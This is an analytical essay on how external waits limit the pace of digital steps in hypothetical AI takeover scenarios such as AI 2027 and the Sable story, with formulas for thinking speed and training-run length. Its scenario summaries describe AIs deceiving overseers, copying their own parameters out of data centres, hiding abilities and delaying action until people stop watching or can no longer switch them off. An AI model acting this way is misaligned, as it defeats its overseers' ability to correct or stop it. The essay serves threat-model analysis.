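# Fixed Delays in the Digital Steps of Hypothetical AI Takeover Plans

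## Thinking time and waiting time in a software-only plan

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Researchers and forecasters sometimes write step-by-step scenarios of how one could happen. Some steps are physical, such as building robots or factories. Others are digital, meaning they need only computers, networks and online contact. Digital steps include training a new model, writing a program, renting servers and negotiating by email.

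Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people and can copy software in moments, so scenario writers have some basis for treating the digital steps as nearly instant, as they often do. The gwern.net essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes future hardware on which an AI could write and run a custom program before a network ping (a short test signal from one computer to another) came back. But an AI that needed the answer to the ping would still have to wait for it, however quickly it wrote the program.

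### The time a single step takes

The wall-clock time of a step, which is the time an ordinary clock measures from its start to its end, has two parts. Thinking time, C, is the time a human professional would spend on reasoning, planning and writing. External wait, W, is the time spent waiting for a machine, a service or another party. If an AI does its thinking s times as fast as the professional, the step takes

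T = C/s + W

The speed-up factor s divides only the first term, thinking time. A step with nine days of thinking and one day of waiting takes 10 days for a human professional (s = 1). At s = 10, the thinking shrinks to 0.9 days and the step takes 1.9 days, so a mind ten times faster finishes the step only about five times faster. At s = 100, the step takes 1.09 days, and no value of s brings it below one day. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

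That one day is the floor, the wall-clock time that would remain if thinking took no time. The external share is the fraction of wall-clock time spent on external waits. Here it is 10% at human speed, 53% at s = 10 and 92% at s = 100. A delay that is minor for a human team can therefore take up most of a fast AI's schedule.

The formula makes two simplifications. First, it adds thinking time to waiting time, although an AI can think while it waits. The gwern.net essay gives the example of a model that plans its response to each of the most likely answers while a user is still replying. With perfect overlap, a step takes only as long as the longer of its two parts, so the worked example would take one day at s = 10 instead of 1.9, though the floor would not change. Second, the formula holds W fixed, but a more capable planner might find a route with fewer waits, or need only one test run where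 a person would need three.

### Several steps together

Most plans have steps that can run at the same time, so adding up the durations of all the steps overstates how long the plan takes. The plan takes as long as its critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. A step off that chain has slack, which is how much longer it could take without delaying the plan.

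Suppose a software project has three steps. Ordering rented servers takes a day of preparation and then a day of waiting for the supplier. Writing the program takes five days of thinking and no waiting, and can happen at the same time as the order. Installing the program on the servers takes another day of thinking and cannot start until both are ready. At human speed, the critical path is the writing and then the installation, so the project takes six days. The server order has three days of slack. The external share is zero because the only wait is off the critical path.

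At s = 10, the program takes half a day and the installation takes 0.1 days. The server order still takes 1.1 days, so the critical path now runs through it. The project takes 1.2 days. The supplier's one day is 83% of that, and no increase in s can bring the total below one day.

Dividing a human schedule by s therefore gives the wrong answer. For example, six days divided by ten is 0.6 days, half the true figure. Looking for waits only on the human critical path also fails, because that path has none in this case. Estimating the schedule for a faster mind requires finding the longest chain again, using each step's thinking time and waiting time.

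### How fast AI systems think

Estimates of s sometimes start from hardware. Synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. The clock in a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, which is at least ten million times as fast. Erdil (2024) argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that this ratio doesn't show how much faster a model thinks, because no useful piece of its computation fits into a single tick.

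Erdil estimates how fast a language model can write, starting from the length of one tick on Nvidia's A100 chip. Reading from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. With other overheads added, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model writes in tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and must finish each token before starting the next. A typical language model has on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run one after another. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token. This gives about 50 tokens per second, which Erdil describes as not far from human reading speed.

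The argument about clock speed still holds, but the figure of 50 is out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The service uses chips from Cerebras. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's blog, attributes the gain to data movement. A GPU has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, while Cerebras stores them on a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. GPUs have become faster too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra runs on Nvidia's chips and produces tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. Even at 750 tokens per second, a one-gigahertz clock ticks 1.3 million times for each token.

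Most models run well below that speed in ordinary use. The following figures come from the *LLM Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. They date from late 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in the firm's rankings. The words in brackets show how much reasoning the user requested, and the index is the firm's combined score for capability.

| Model | Tokens per second | Seconds for a 500-token answer, thinking included | Index |
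|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 158 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 91 | 23 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 633 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 356 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 50 | 13 | 43 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 428 | 7 | 14 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 0.9 | no score |

Tokens per second is also a poor measure of s. At 94 tokens per second, Claude Opus 5.5 could write 500 tokens in about five seconds, but at its maximum setting the answer takes over ten minutes, nearly all of it spent reasoning before the answer begins. A comment under Erdil's post estimates that a fast human typist produces about one word per second and a model running at 50 tokens per second produces perhaps 20. At that rate, a person would need a little over three minutes just to type a 500-token answer, which is less than GPT-6 Astra takes at its maximum setting. The person would also need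 time to work out what to type, and that time depends on the question, so s has no single value even for one model on one day.

Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from the high setting to medium lowers its index score by two points and makes it answer almost seven times sooner. The very fast models in the table either are much weaker or have no score. This fits a point from the same discussion that models with fewer layers are faster but give worse answers.

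Completion times for whole tasks are a better guide. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, and that GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. Some published task times exclude the waits. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* gives a time per task equal to the number of tokens divided by the output speed, which corresponds to C/s without W.

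One commercial test allows a rough check of the formula. Er ran GPT-5.6 Sol in standard and Ultrafast modes on GDPval, a set of economically valuable office tasks. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times sooner, although it can produce tokens up to 14 times as fast. If the full factor of 14 applied throughout, T = C/s + W implies that about 12% of the standard mode's time went to things that faster output does not shorten. The same waits would make up about 65% of the total in Ultrafast mode, and would limit the gain over standard mode to roughly ninefold, however fast the output became. These numbers are rough because 14 is a maximum. The real factor on these tasks may have been lower, which would mean a smaller share of waiting. The test was also the chip maker's own.

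Output may still become much faster. The gwern.net essay starts from a demonstration in which a model finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds, and estimates that combined improvements, such as shorter internal reasoning, smaller models and chips with one model's parameters wired in, could cut this to about 10 milliseconds. The estimate is openly speculative, and nobody has built such a system. If it proved right, C/s would be close to zero for many steps, and their length would be almost entirely W.

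### One faster mind or many copies

An AI developer can also get work done sooner by running more copies of a model, though this doesn't make any single copy faster. Erdil's limit of 50 tokens per second applies only to sequential tokens, where each depends on the ones before it. In the 20 milliseconds that one such token takes, a chip can work on many separate requests, and more chips can handle more requests.

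Extra copies of an AI save time when the work can be split into independent parts. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts in about the time one copy takes to read one. They save much less time on a long proof in which each line depends on the one before, although they can try a thousand approaches at once and keep the first that works.

The two kinds of speed also affect waits differently. Suppose a program needs ten tests, each of which takes an hour no matter how many copies are running or how fast they think. If the tests are independent and there are enough machines, they can all run at once, and the wait is one hour instead of ten. If each result determines the next test, more copies don't shorten the ten-hour wait, and faster thinking saves time only between tests.

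Erdil recommends comparing AI and human thought by throughput, the total amount of computation per second. That seems right for estimating how much work all AI systems can do together. But a plan's completion date depends on its longest chain of dependent steps, where sequential speed matters and extra throughput often goes unused.

### When thinking is the bottleneck

With current models, thinking can still be the slow part. Most tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) don't show this, because the simulated world pauses until the model finishes its turn. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), however, the simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text. Its agents use a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. In one of the scenarios that depend on timing, the agent has to message several colleagues about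 who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

The researchers ran these timed scenarios twice, once normally and once with the delay from text generation removed. Without the delay, the success rate of GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Nothing else about the models changed, so the delay explains GPT-5's failures in about a third of the scenarios. It does not explain the other two thirds, which GPT-5 still failed without the delay.

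Froger and colleagues found that more reasoning improved GPT-5's results on long tasks but worsened them on timed ones. As they raised its reasoning effort from minimal to low to high, its score on scenarios that require a long series of actions in the right order rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, while its score on timed scenarios fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0%. They suggest that agents should think briefly by default and deeply only when necessary. Some of the timed scenarios also required several actions at once within a short window, which an agent taking one action at a time could not manage, so part of the remedy there is to act in parallel rather than think faster.

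These models date from 2025, and faster ones have followed, but the trade-off remains. A model that spent ten minutes on an answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 does at its maximum setting, would miss a three-minute deadline. People may not keep up either. They could solve every Gaia2 scenario, but they took longer than all the models, partly because they had to use the test's own interface.

Later tests deal with time in different ways. In *GPTNT* (2026), where models cooperate in a video game about defusing a bomb, every token uses up real time on the bomb's clock. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) counts each turn as 30 simulated seconds, whatever the model's actual speed, so that a missed deadline reflects poor judgement or a poor order of work. This is a sensible way to measure judgement, but the score doesn't show whether a model could have met the same deadline in an actual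 office.

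## Listing the digital steps of a takeover scenario and what each waits for

The formula T = C/s + W gives the length of one step, so applying it to a takeover scenario means first dividing the story into steps. Scenario writers have little reason to do this. They write in dated chapters, and one sentence can contain several waits.

Three scenarios from 2025 illustrate the digital steps of a takeover. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models automate AI research, deceive their overseers and eventually take control. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) follows U3, a model that automates its developer's research, secretly gains control of the developer's computers and spreads copies of itself abroad. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) tells the story of Sable, an AI built by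 a fictional company, Galvanic.

### Turning a story into a list

A new step begins wherever one thing has to finish before the next can start. The scenario describes the deployment of the final model in OpenBrain's series in one sentence: "After some debate on alignment and control issues, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally." (Alignment means getting an AI's goals to match what its developers intended.) This covers at least three steps. First, someone prepares the evidence for the debate, which is mostly thinking. Then the company's leaders discuss it and decide, at the speed of human meetings. Finally, the company frees enough chips to run 400,000 copies of the model. A faster mind would greatly shorten the first step but hardly change the other two.

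For each step, the list should record which steps come before it, what it waits for, how long the writer expects it to take and whether it needs anything physical. A digital list leaves out physical steps, but their place in the order still matters. For example, a program that controls a factory's robots cannot start work until somebody has built the factory.

Only some of the numbers in a scenario are durations. Agent-4 appears in September 2027 and Agent-5 in November, which leaves one to three months for designing Agent-5, but the dates don't show how much of that time the work needed. Thinking speeds can also look like durations. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, a century has passed within the Agent-5 collective by mid-2028, a figure they get by multiplying six months of wall-clock time by a thinking speed 200 times that of a human.

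The dates are not sums of waits either. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the web edition of *AI 2027* put the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, between 2028 and 2035. The team wrote the story forwards, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and supported it with separate research on computing power. But they think AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depict, so the gap between two chapters is weak evidence about any single wait.

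### The durations in the scenarios

The table below lists the main digital steps in the takeover ending of *AI 2027* and in the Sable story. The Sable entries follow SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book to explain how a video version differs from it. A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, so anyone who copies the file containing them has copied the model.

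| Scenario | Digital step | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Train a model using 10²⁸ operations | 150 days |
| AI 2027 | Copy Agent-2's parameters out of a data centre | Under 2 hours |
| AI 2027 | Use the copied model to make a rival's data centres run efficiently | A month or so |
| AI 2027 | Copy Agent-3's parameters after the company closes its fast links | Over 3 months |
| AI 2027 | Test Agent-3 | "Months" |
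| AI 2027 | Train Agent-4 | About 3 weeks |
| AI 2027 | Win approval to deploy Agent-5 | None |
| AI 2027 | Become a trusted adviser to most senior US officials | A few months |
| AI 2027 | Reach a secret agreement with China's leading AI | None |
| Sable | Work on maths problems overnight | 16 hours |
| Sable | Wait for Galvanic to train it further | Until the next day |
| Sable | Wait for release to corporate customers | Days |
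| Sable | Copy its own parameters out of Galvanic | None |
| Sable | Obtain 2,000 GPUs | None |
| Sable | Wait for the public release of a smaller version | None |
| Sable | Gather money and influence | 2 months |
| Sable | Understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself | 3 years from the start |

Clymer's title gives two years for a plan that also includes a war and a pandemic, so two years is an upper limit on the time the digital steps take, not an estimate of it.

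In most of the steps without a stated time, the AI needs something from somebody else. Sable needs 2,000 GPUs and has to wait for Galvanic to finish and release a product. Agent-5 needs a committee's approval. A reader who adds up only the stated times would treat these steps as instant.

The two entries for copying a model show how much a wait can depend on the defenders. Chinese agents take Agent-2's parameters in under two hours. OpenBrain later closes many of its fast connections, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that stealing Agent-3 would then take over three months, about a thousand times longer. Agent-3's file is about four times larger, which explains only a little of the difference. The rest comes from OpenBrain's decision to slow the link, which would also limit a cleverer thief.

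The training runs differ in length for a similar reason. The 150-day run uses the data centres OpenBrain is building in late 2025. Agent-4's run takes three weeks in 2027 because the company has many more chips by then. Kokotajlo and colleagues base the three weeks on 100 million H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU, but their figures for the month before imply that OpenBrain has only about 17 million. In August 2027, a Chinese site with 5 million H100-equivalents holds 60% of China's AI computing power, and China has 10% of the world's while OpenBrain has 20%. With a sixth of the chips, the same run would take about 18 weeks, and Agent-4 would arrive around the end of the year instead of in September.

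Sable reasons in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers that it uses in place of words. In the passage that AI in Context quote, its overnight run produces 100 vectors a second on each of 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours. If each vector were worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute would need 14,000 years to think them all. Nearly all of that figure comes from GPUs working in parallel. A single GPU is only about 30 times faster than the person, and 30 is the better guide to s for sequential thinking.

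The longest digital step in the table is Sable's effort to understand itself. SuperSummary does not explain why this takes three years. If Sable spends most of that time thinking, a faster Sable would finish much sooner. But it may instead be waiting for chips, since for part of those three years every GPU in the world is busy working out individual treatments during a pandemic, at first taking an hour per patient.

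### Five kinds of wait

The waits in these stories, and in digital work generally, can be sorted by what has to happen before they end.

Computation is the time a machine takes to run a job, such as a training run, a set of software tests or Sable's night of mathematics. A wait for scarce resources happens before the job can start, because the chips, servers or money are not yet available. Distance and bandwidth determine how long data takes to travel. Distance delays even the shortest message, while bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, matters mainly for large files.

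The fourth kind is rules set by services. A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time, and a holding period makes every user wait a fixed time before an action takes effect. None of the stated times in the table comes from such a rule, although an AI that spent two months earning money online would probably encounter many. The last kind is other parties' choices, such as a reply to an email, a committee's vote or a company's release date.

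One step can involve several kinds of delay. A customer who asks a cloud company for a thousand GPUs might wait because none are free, because new accounts have a low quota, or because a salesperson has not answered. These causes look the same from outside. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the customer would still wait if one of them disappeared. If the customer would still wait when the company had plenty of idle GPUs, the cause is a rule or a person.

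| Kind of wait | Faster thinking | More copies of the AI | More money | Another route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Not for a job already running, but it may find a method that needs fewer or smaller jobs | Only for jobs that can run separately, and only if there are spare chips | Often, by spreading the job over more chips, up to a limit | Adapt an existing model instead of training a new one |
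| Scarce resources | No, except by reducing the amount needed | No. Each copy needs chips of its own | Usually, until the supply runs out | Use another supplier or older chips |
| Distance and bandwidth | Not distance, but it may find a way to send less data | Copies at the far end can avoid repeated messages | Buys a wider link but can't beat the speed of light | Move the program to the data |
| Rules set by services | No | Sometimes for a cap on each user, not for a holding period | Often raises a rate limit, seldom shortens a holding period | Use a service with different rules |
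| Other parties' choices | Better messages may need fewer rounds, but each reply takes as long | Can approach many people at once, but can't hurry one particular person | Sometimes | Find someone who already agrees, or deal with another AI |

*AI 2027* has an example of the last column. By June 2027, a shortage of computing power is holding back OpenBrain's research, so the company starts no new giant training runs and instead trains its existing model almost continuously. Agent-2 had already been trained this way, with new parameters every day. The company no longer has to wait for a 150-day run to finish before it benefits, although such a run would still take just as long.

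Faster thinking can also make a wait longer. People at OpenBrain need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. If every result needs a human check, the backlog grows each day the model works, and it grows faster if the model speeds up. OpenBrain shortens the wait by having Agent-2 do much of the checking, but this means relying on a weaker AI to watch a stronger one.

The scenario's fastest period also depends on an assumption about how much computation experiments need. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns from extra coding. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think 50 times faster than humans, and a year's worth of progress takes about a week,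 including the time spent running experiments. Even if thinking took no time, the company would have to fit the experiments a human team would run over a year into seven days, while still short of chips to run them. This could happen if Agent-4 needed far fewer experiments, or much smaller ones, to learn the same things. That isn't absurd, since each copy is a better researcher than any human in the story. Otherwise, progress that autumn would likely be slower than the scenario describes.

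The AI chooses some delays itself. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing politics and gains influence gradually. According to a note in the scenario, it cares much more about reliability than speed. Similarly, on its first night, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention. These delays belong with those that depend on other parties' choices, since the AI is waiting for people to trust it or to stop watching closely. They also mean that a plan can take much longer than its minimum time, because an AI that could finish in weeks might prefer to take years.

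### The disagreement over pace

The argument for a very fast takeover starts with the fact that money, computers and people willing to work can all be reached online. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) would therefore not have to build anything before it began. It could run a huge number of copies, each trying a different way to acquire money, computers or human help. Someone who reasons like this might expect it to have large sums of money and access to most of the world's computers within days or weeks.

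The argument assumes that the waits run at the same time, that a few successes are enough, and that each copy needs little hardware. Ordinary computers around the world could host a great many copies if one chip can support a copy as capable as a person, but if each copy needs a rack of linked GPUs, most will be waiting for hardware.

A sceptic can reply that attempts affect one another. Payments have to clear before they can fund servers, and the servers have to be running before they can host anything, so extra copies of the AI do not shorten that part of the plan. Defenders also react to attempts. After the first theft at OpenBrain, the next would have taken months, and a real company that noticed a failed attempt might close the same route to every other copy. Making a thousand attempts therefore carries little risk only if the failures go unnoticed. This objection is somewhat weaker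 if the AI seldom fails, as people who expect a fast takeover usually assume.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a faster course plausible, but more because the story could have taken a different route. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they call the story an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the overnight run to superintelligence, without the months of gathering money and influence. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the slower version because a sudden leap would have felt less plausible to readers, and because it let them show how many options an escaped AI would have. The two months in the table are therefore a storytelling choice that they would not defend as a minimum.

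Their shortcut assumes that an AI can get most of what it needs inside its developer's data centre. That would remove the waits for customers, suppliers and the public, which make up much of the story's first months. It would not remove the wait for computation, because self-improvement normally takes experiments, training runs or both. There is also reason for caution in the story itself, where Sable tries to improve itself soon after it escapes, finds that further training would change its goals, and needs years to find a safer method. A defender could answer that three years is as arbitrary as the two months, and that a Sable with all of Galvanic's chips might have found the method in its first week.

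Yudkowsky and Soares cite the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as examples of sudden leaps. These are better evidence that a development can surprise people than that it happens quickly, because the bomb took years of secret work and OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT before the public could use it. Still, people who hope to stop a takeover have only the time between noticing it and losing control. A slow plan could seem as sudden to them as a fast one if most of the waiting happens out of sight.

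In the argument for a slower pace, intelligence is one limiting factor among several. Adding glucose to bacteria that are short of it speeds up their growth only until another reaction in the cell becomes the slowest. Similarly, once an AI has plenty of intelligence, its pace may depend on how quickly it can gather resources and learn facts that nobody has yet measured. Knowing how long an AI takes to become superintelligent would then be little help in predicting how long it takes to gain power.

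Suppose half of today's scientific effort is theory and half is experiment, and AI makes the theory instant. Science would then go only twice as fast. This estimate is deliberately cautious, since a better planner would also skip many unnecessary experiments. To estimate an upper limit on the speedup, a historian could take an established field such as biochemistry and count the fewest experiments that would have been enough with hindsight. Scientists actually ran many more than that.

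People who make the argument about limiting factors mostly have physical experiments in mind, and they may exempt AI research because it happens inside computers. That exemption seems too broad, since OpenBrain's research is entirely digital and a shortage of computing power still holds it back. A better objection is that the argument doesn't establish how long the delay will be. Every process has a slowest step, but that step can be short. In a digital plan, it might be a two-hour file transfer or a few months of winning officials' trust, and the argument applies equally well to both.

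## How long training and fine-tuning runs take

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's 10²⁸-operation training run lasts 150 days, while the run for a later and more capable model takes three weeks. A short formula is enough to check such figures:

duration = operations / (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Operations are the individual additions and multiplications in the run. Speed per chip is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is below 1 because chips lose time moving data and waiting for one another. The examples below assume a speed per chip of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a theoretical maximum of twice that speed for Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

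Training a large model with 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips takes five million seconds, or 58 days, if the chips together do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Fine-tuning is a shorter training run that adapts an existing model. A fine-tuning run of 10²³ operations on 1,000 of the same chips takes 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. It needs a thousandth of the arithmetic but takes a twentieth as long, because it uses a fiftieth of the chips. At the same speed per chip, OpenBrain's 150-day run would need about 1.9 million chips.

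Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a common rule that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result for a given amount of computation. By that rule, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

Published times for small runs can be used to check the formula. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to combine different kinds of training data, reports times for two models trained on Nvidia GH200 chips, which are about as fast as the H100. A model with one billion parameters took about 15 hours on 16 chips, where the formula predicts eight. One with four billion took about 53 hours on 32 chips, where the formula predicts 42. Both runs used default code without special optimisation, and their utilisation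 was roughly 23% and 31%. Better software could therefore have shortened the first run by more than 40% on the same chips. An AI good at programming could reduce a wait for computation by making this kind of improvement.

The formula covers only the run itself. It leaves out the time spent finding chips and doing trial experiments, and any decision to start late, such as Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run until January 2027.

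### Why more chips stop helping

The formula's prediction that doubling the chips halves the duration holds only up to a point, because training steps must run in order. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate the gradient, which is the set of parameter changes that would improve the model's predictions. The chips then update the parameters. Thousands of chips can share one batch, but none can finish work on the next batch until it receives the updated parameters.

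The number of updates is the amount of text divided by the batch size. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 7.1 trillion tokens in batches of about 16.8 million, or about 423,000 updates. If a run needs 500,000 updates and each takes at least one second, the run takes at least 5.8 days, however many chips it uses. In the 58-day example, 500,000 updates would take ten seconds each. Ten times as many chips might cut that to one second, but if one second is the minimum, adding more chips would not shorten the run any further.

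Larger batches would mean fewer updates, but they have a useful maximum size. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the text, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Once it is accurate enough, extra text in the batch adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote a formula from 2018 for the improvement from one update:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b_noise / b)

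Here b is the batch size and b_noise measures how noisy the gradient is. A batch equal to b_noise gives half the maximum improvement per update, and a batch ten times larger gives 91%, so ten times the text gives only 1.8 times the progress. Even an unlimited batch would only halve the number of updates needed with a batch equal to b_noise. The critical batch size is the size at which these diminishing returns set in.

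Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data, not model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses their fitted formula, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 for D training tokens. For 18 trillion tokens, this gives batches of about 39 million tokens and about 470,000 updates, close to the round figure of 500,000. This is a long extrapolation, since the later study applied the formula to at most 152 billion tokens. If the extrapolation holds, training on 100 times more data takes about 11 times more updates.

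*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measures the limit more directly. It starts several short runs from the same partly trained model, each with a different batch size, and finds the largest batch that does as well as the smaller ones. According to the summary of the results in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the critical size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off, and estimates from gradient noise can be too low by orders of magnitude. The low estimates suggest that developers could use larger batches than the theory recommends and finish sooner. But if the critical size stops growing, every further doubling of the data doubles the number of updates.

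Chips also have to exchange data within each update. When more chips share the work, each gets a smaller piece and spends more of its time waiting for data from its own memory or other chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month run on standard H100 clusters, this waiting starts to reduce utilisation above about 10²⁸ operations. In their formula, the limit grows with the square of the run's length, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would reach it if a developer tried to finish in less than about nine days. Beyond that point, using eight times as many chips would make the run only four or five times faster.

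Latency, the delay before even the smallest message or calculation is complete, eventually prevents any further gain in speed. The 4.5-microsecond minimum for a matrix multiplication limits training speed as well as writing speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph double it to 9 microseconds to allow for the network. Their simplified model has 100 blocks of layers, each with two multiplications on the way forward and two steps on the way back that must happen in order, so one update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. They assume batches of four million tokens, which means a 10²⁶-operation run has about 4.6 million updates and takes at least 4.6 hours.

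| Limit on a run of 10²⁶ operations | Duration | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in the first example | 58 days | 50,000 |
| Data movement on standard H100 clusters | About 9 days | About 320,000 |
| Latency begins to reduce utilisation, with the fastest links between chips | About 1 day | About 3 million |
| Latency, with unlimited chips | About 5 hours | Unlimited |

These figures are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their latency estimate reliable to within one or two orders of magnitude in operations, or a factor of about three to ten in duration. Even so, their minimum for one update is nearly 300 times shorter than the one second used in the earlier example, so the one-second figure is a practical assumption, not a physical limit. Most developers would run out of chips long before they reached the last two rows.

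The same limits apply to OpenBrain's three-week run. If it used all 100 million H100-equivalents that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. That is more than a hundred times what standard clusters could do efficiently in three weeks, and slightly more than the fastest links would allow. The run might therefore be possible, but it would need excellent networks or better training methods as well as the chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest models with fewer but wider layers, and training methods that tolerate larger batches, though they are unsure whether either is achievable. An AI researcher might discover such methods.

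### How long runs have lasted

The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of training runs. The last column below gives the number of chips each run would need according to the formula, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation. The developers used various chips, so these are not the actual chip counts.

| Model | Published | Operations | Days | Equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
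| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 600 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 6,400 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 600 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 12,000 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 113,000 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | 600 |

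Training Grok 3 took 17 times as many operations as training GPT-4 but slightly less time. Falcon-180B took about a hundredth as many operations as Grok 3 but twice as long. The number of operations in a run is therefore a poor predictor of how long it takes unless the number of chips is also known.

Training even a modest model can take months on very few chips. *SHARE* (2026) describes language models built for the humanities and social sciences, one of which trained for 656 hours, or 27 days, on eight A100 chips. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, trained on eight chips and then 20, and was about 15% complete after 392 hours. At that average pace, the full run would take about three and a half months, which is longer than Grok 3's run even though it requires several thousand times less arithmetic. An AI that had escaped from its developer with only a handful of chips would face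 similar training times.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of frontier language models (the largest of their time) had grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 models, each among the five largest when released. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and more or faster chips account for the rest.

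Much of the increase seems to have come early. Runs grew from 15 days for GPT-3 to 95 days for GPT-4 in under three years, but the big runs in the table then stayed near 90 days. If run length had grown 1.4 times a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. Three models are too few to disprove a trend fitted to 38, but they are a reason not to assume that the next frontier run will be longer than the last.

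### The economic ceiling of nine months

Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date, a longer run gives the chips more time to work, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and less efficient algorithms. Beyond some length, the developer gets a better model by starting later.

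If efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate g, the useful computation from a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the money, a combined gain of 4.05 times a year. That corresponds to g = 1.4 per year, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the growth rates gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend in run lengths continues, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

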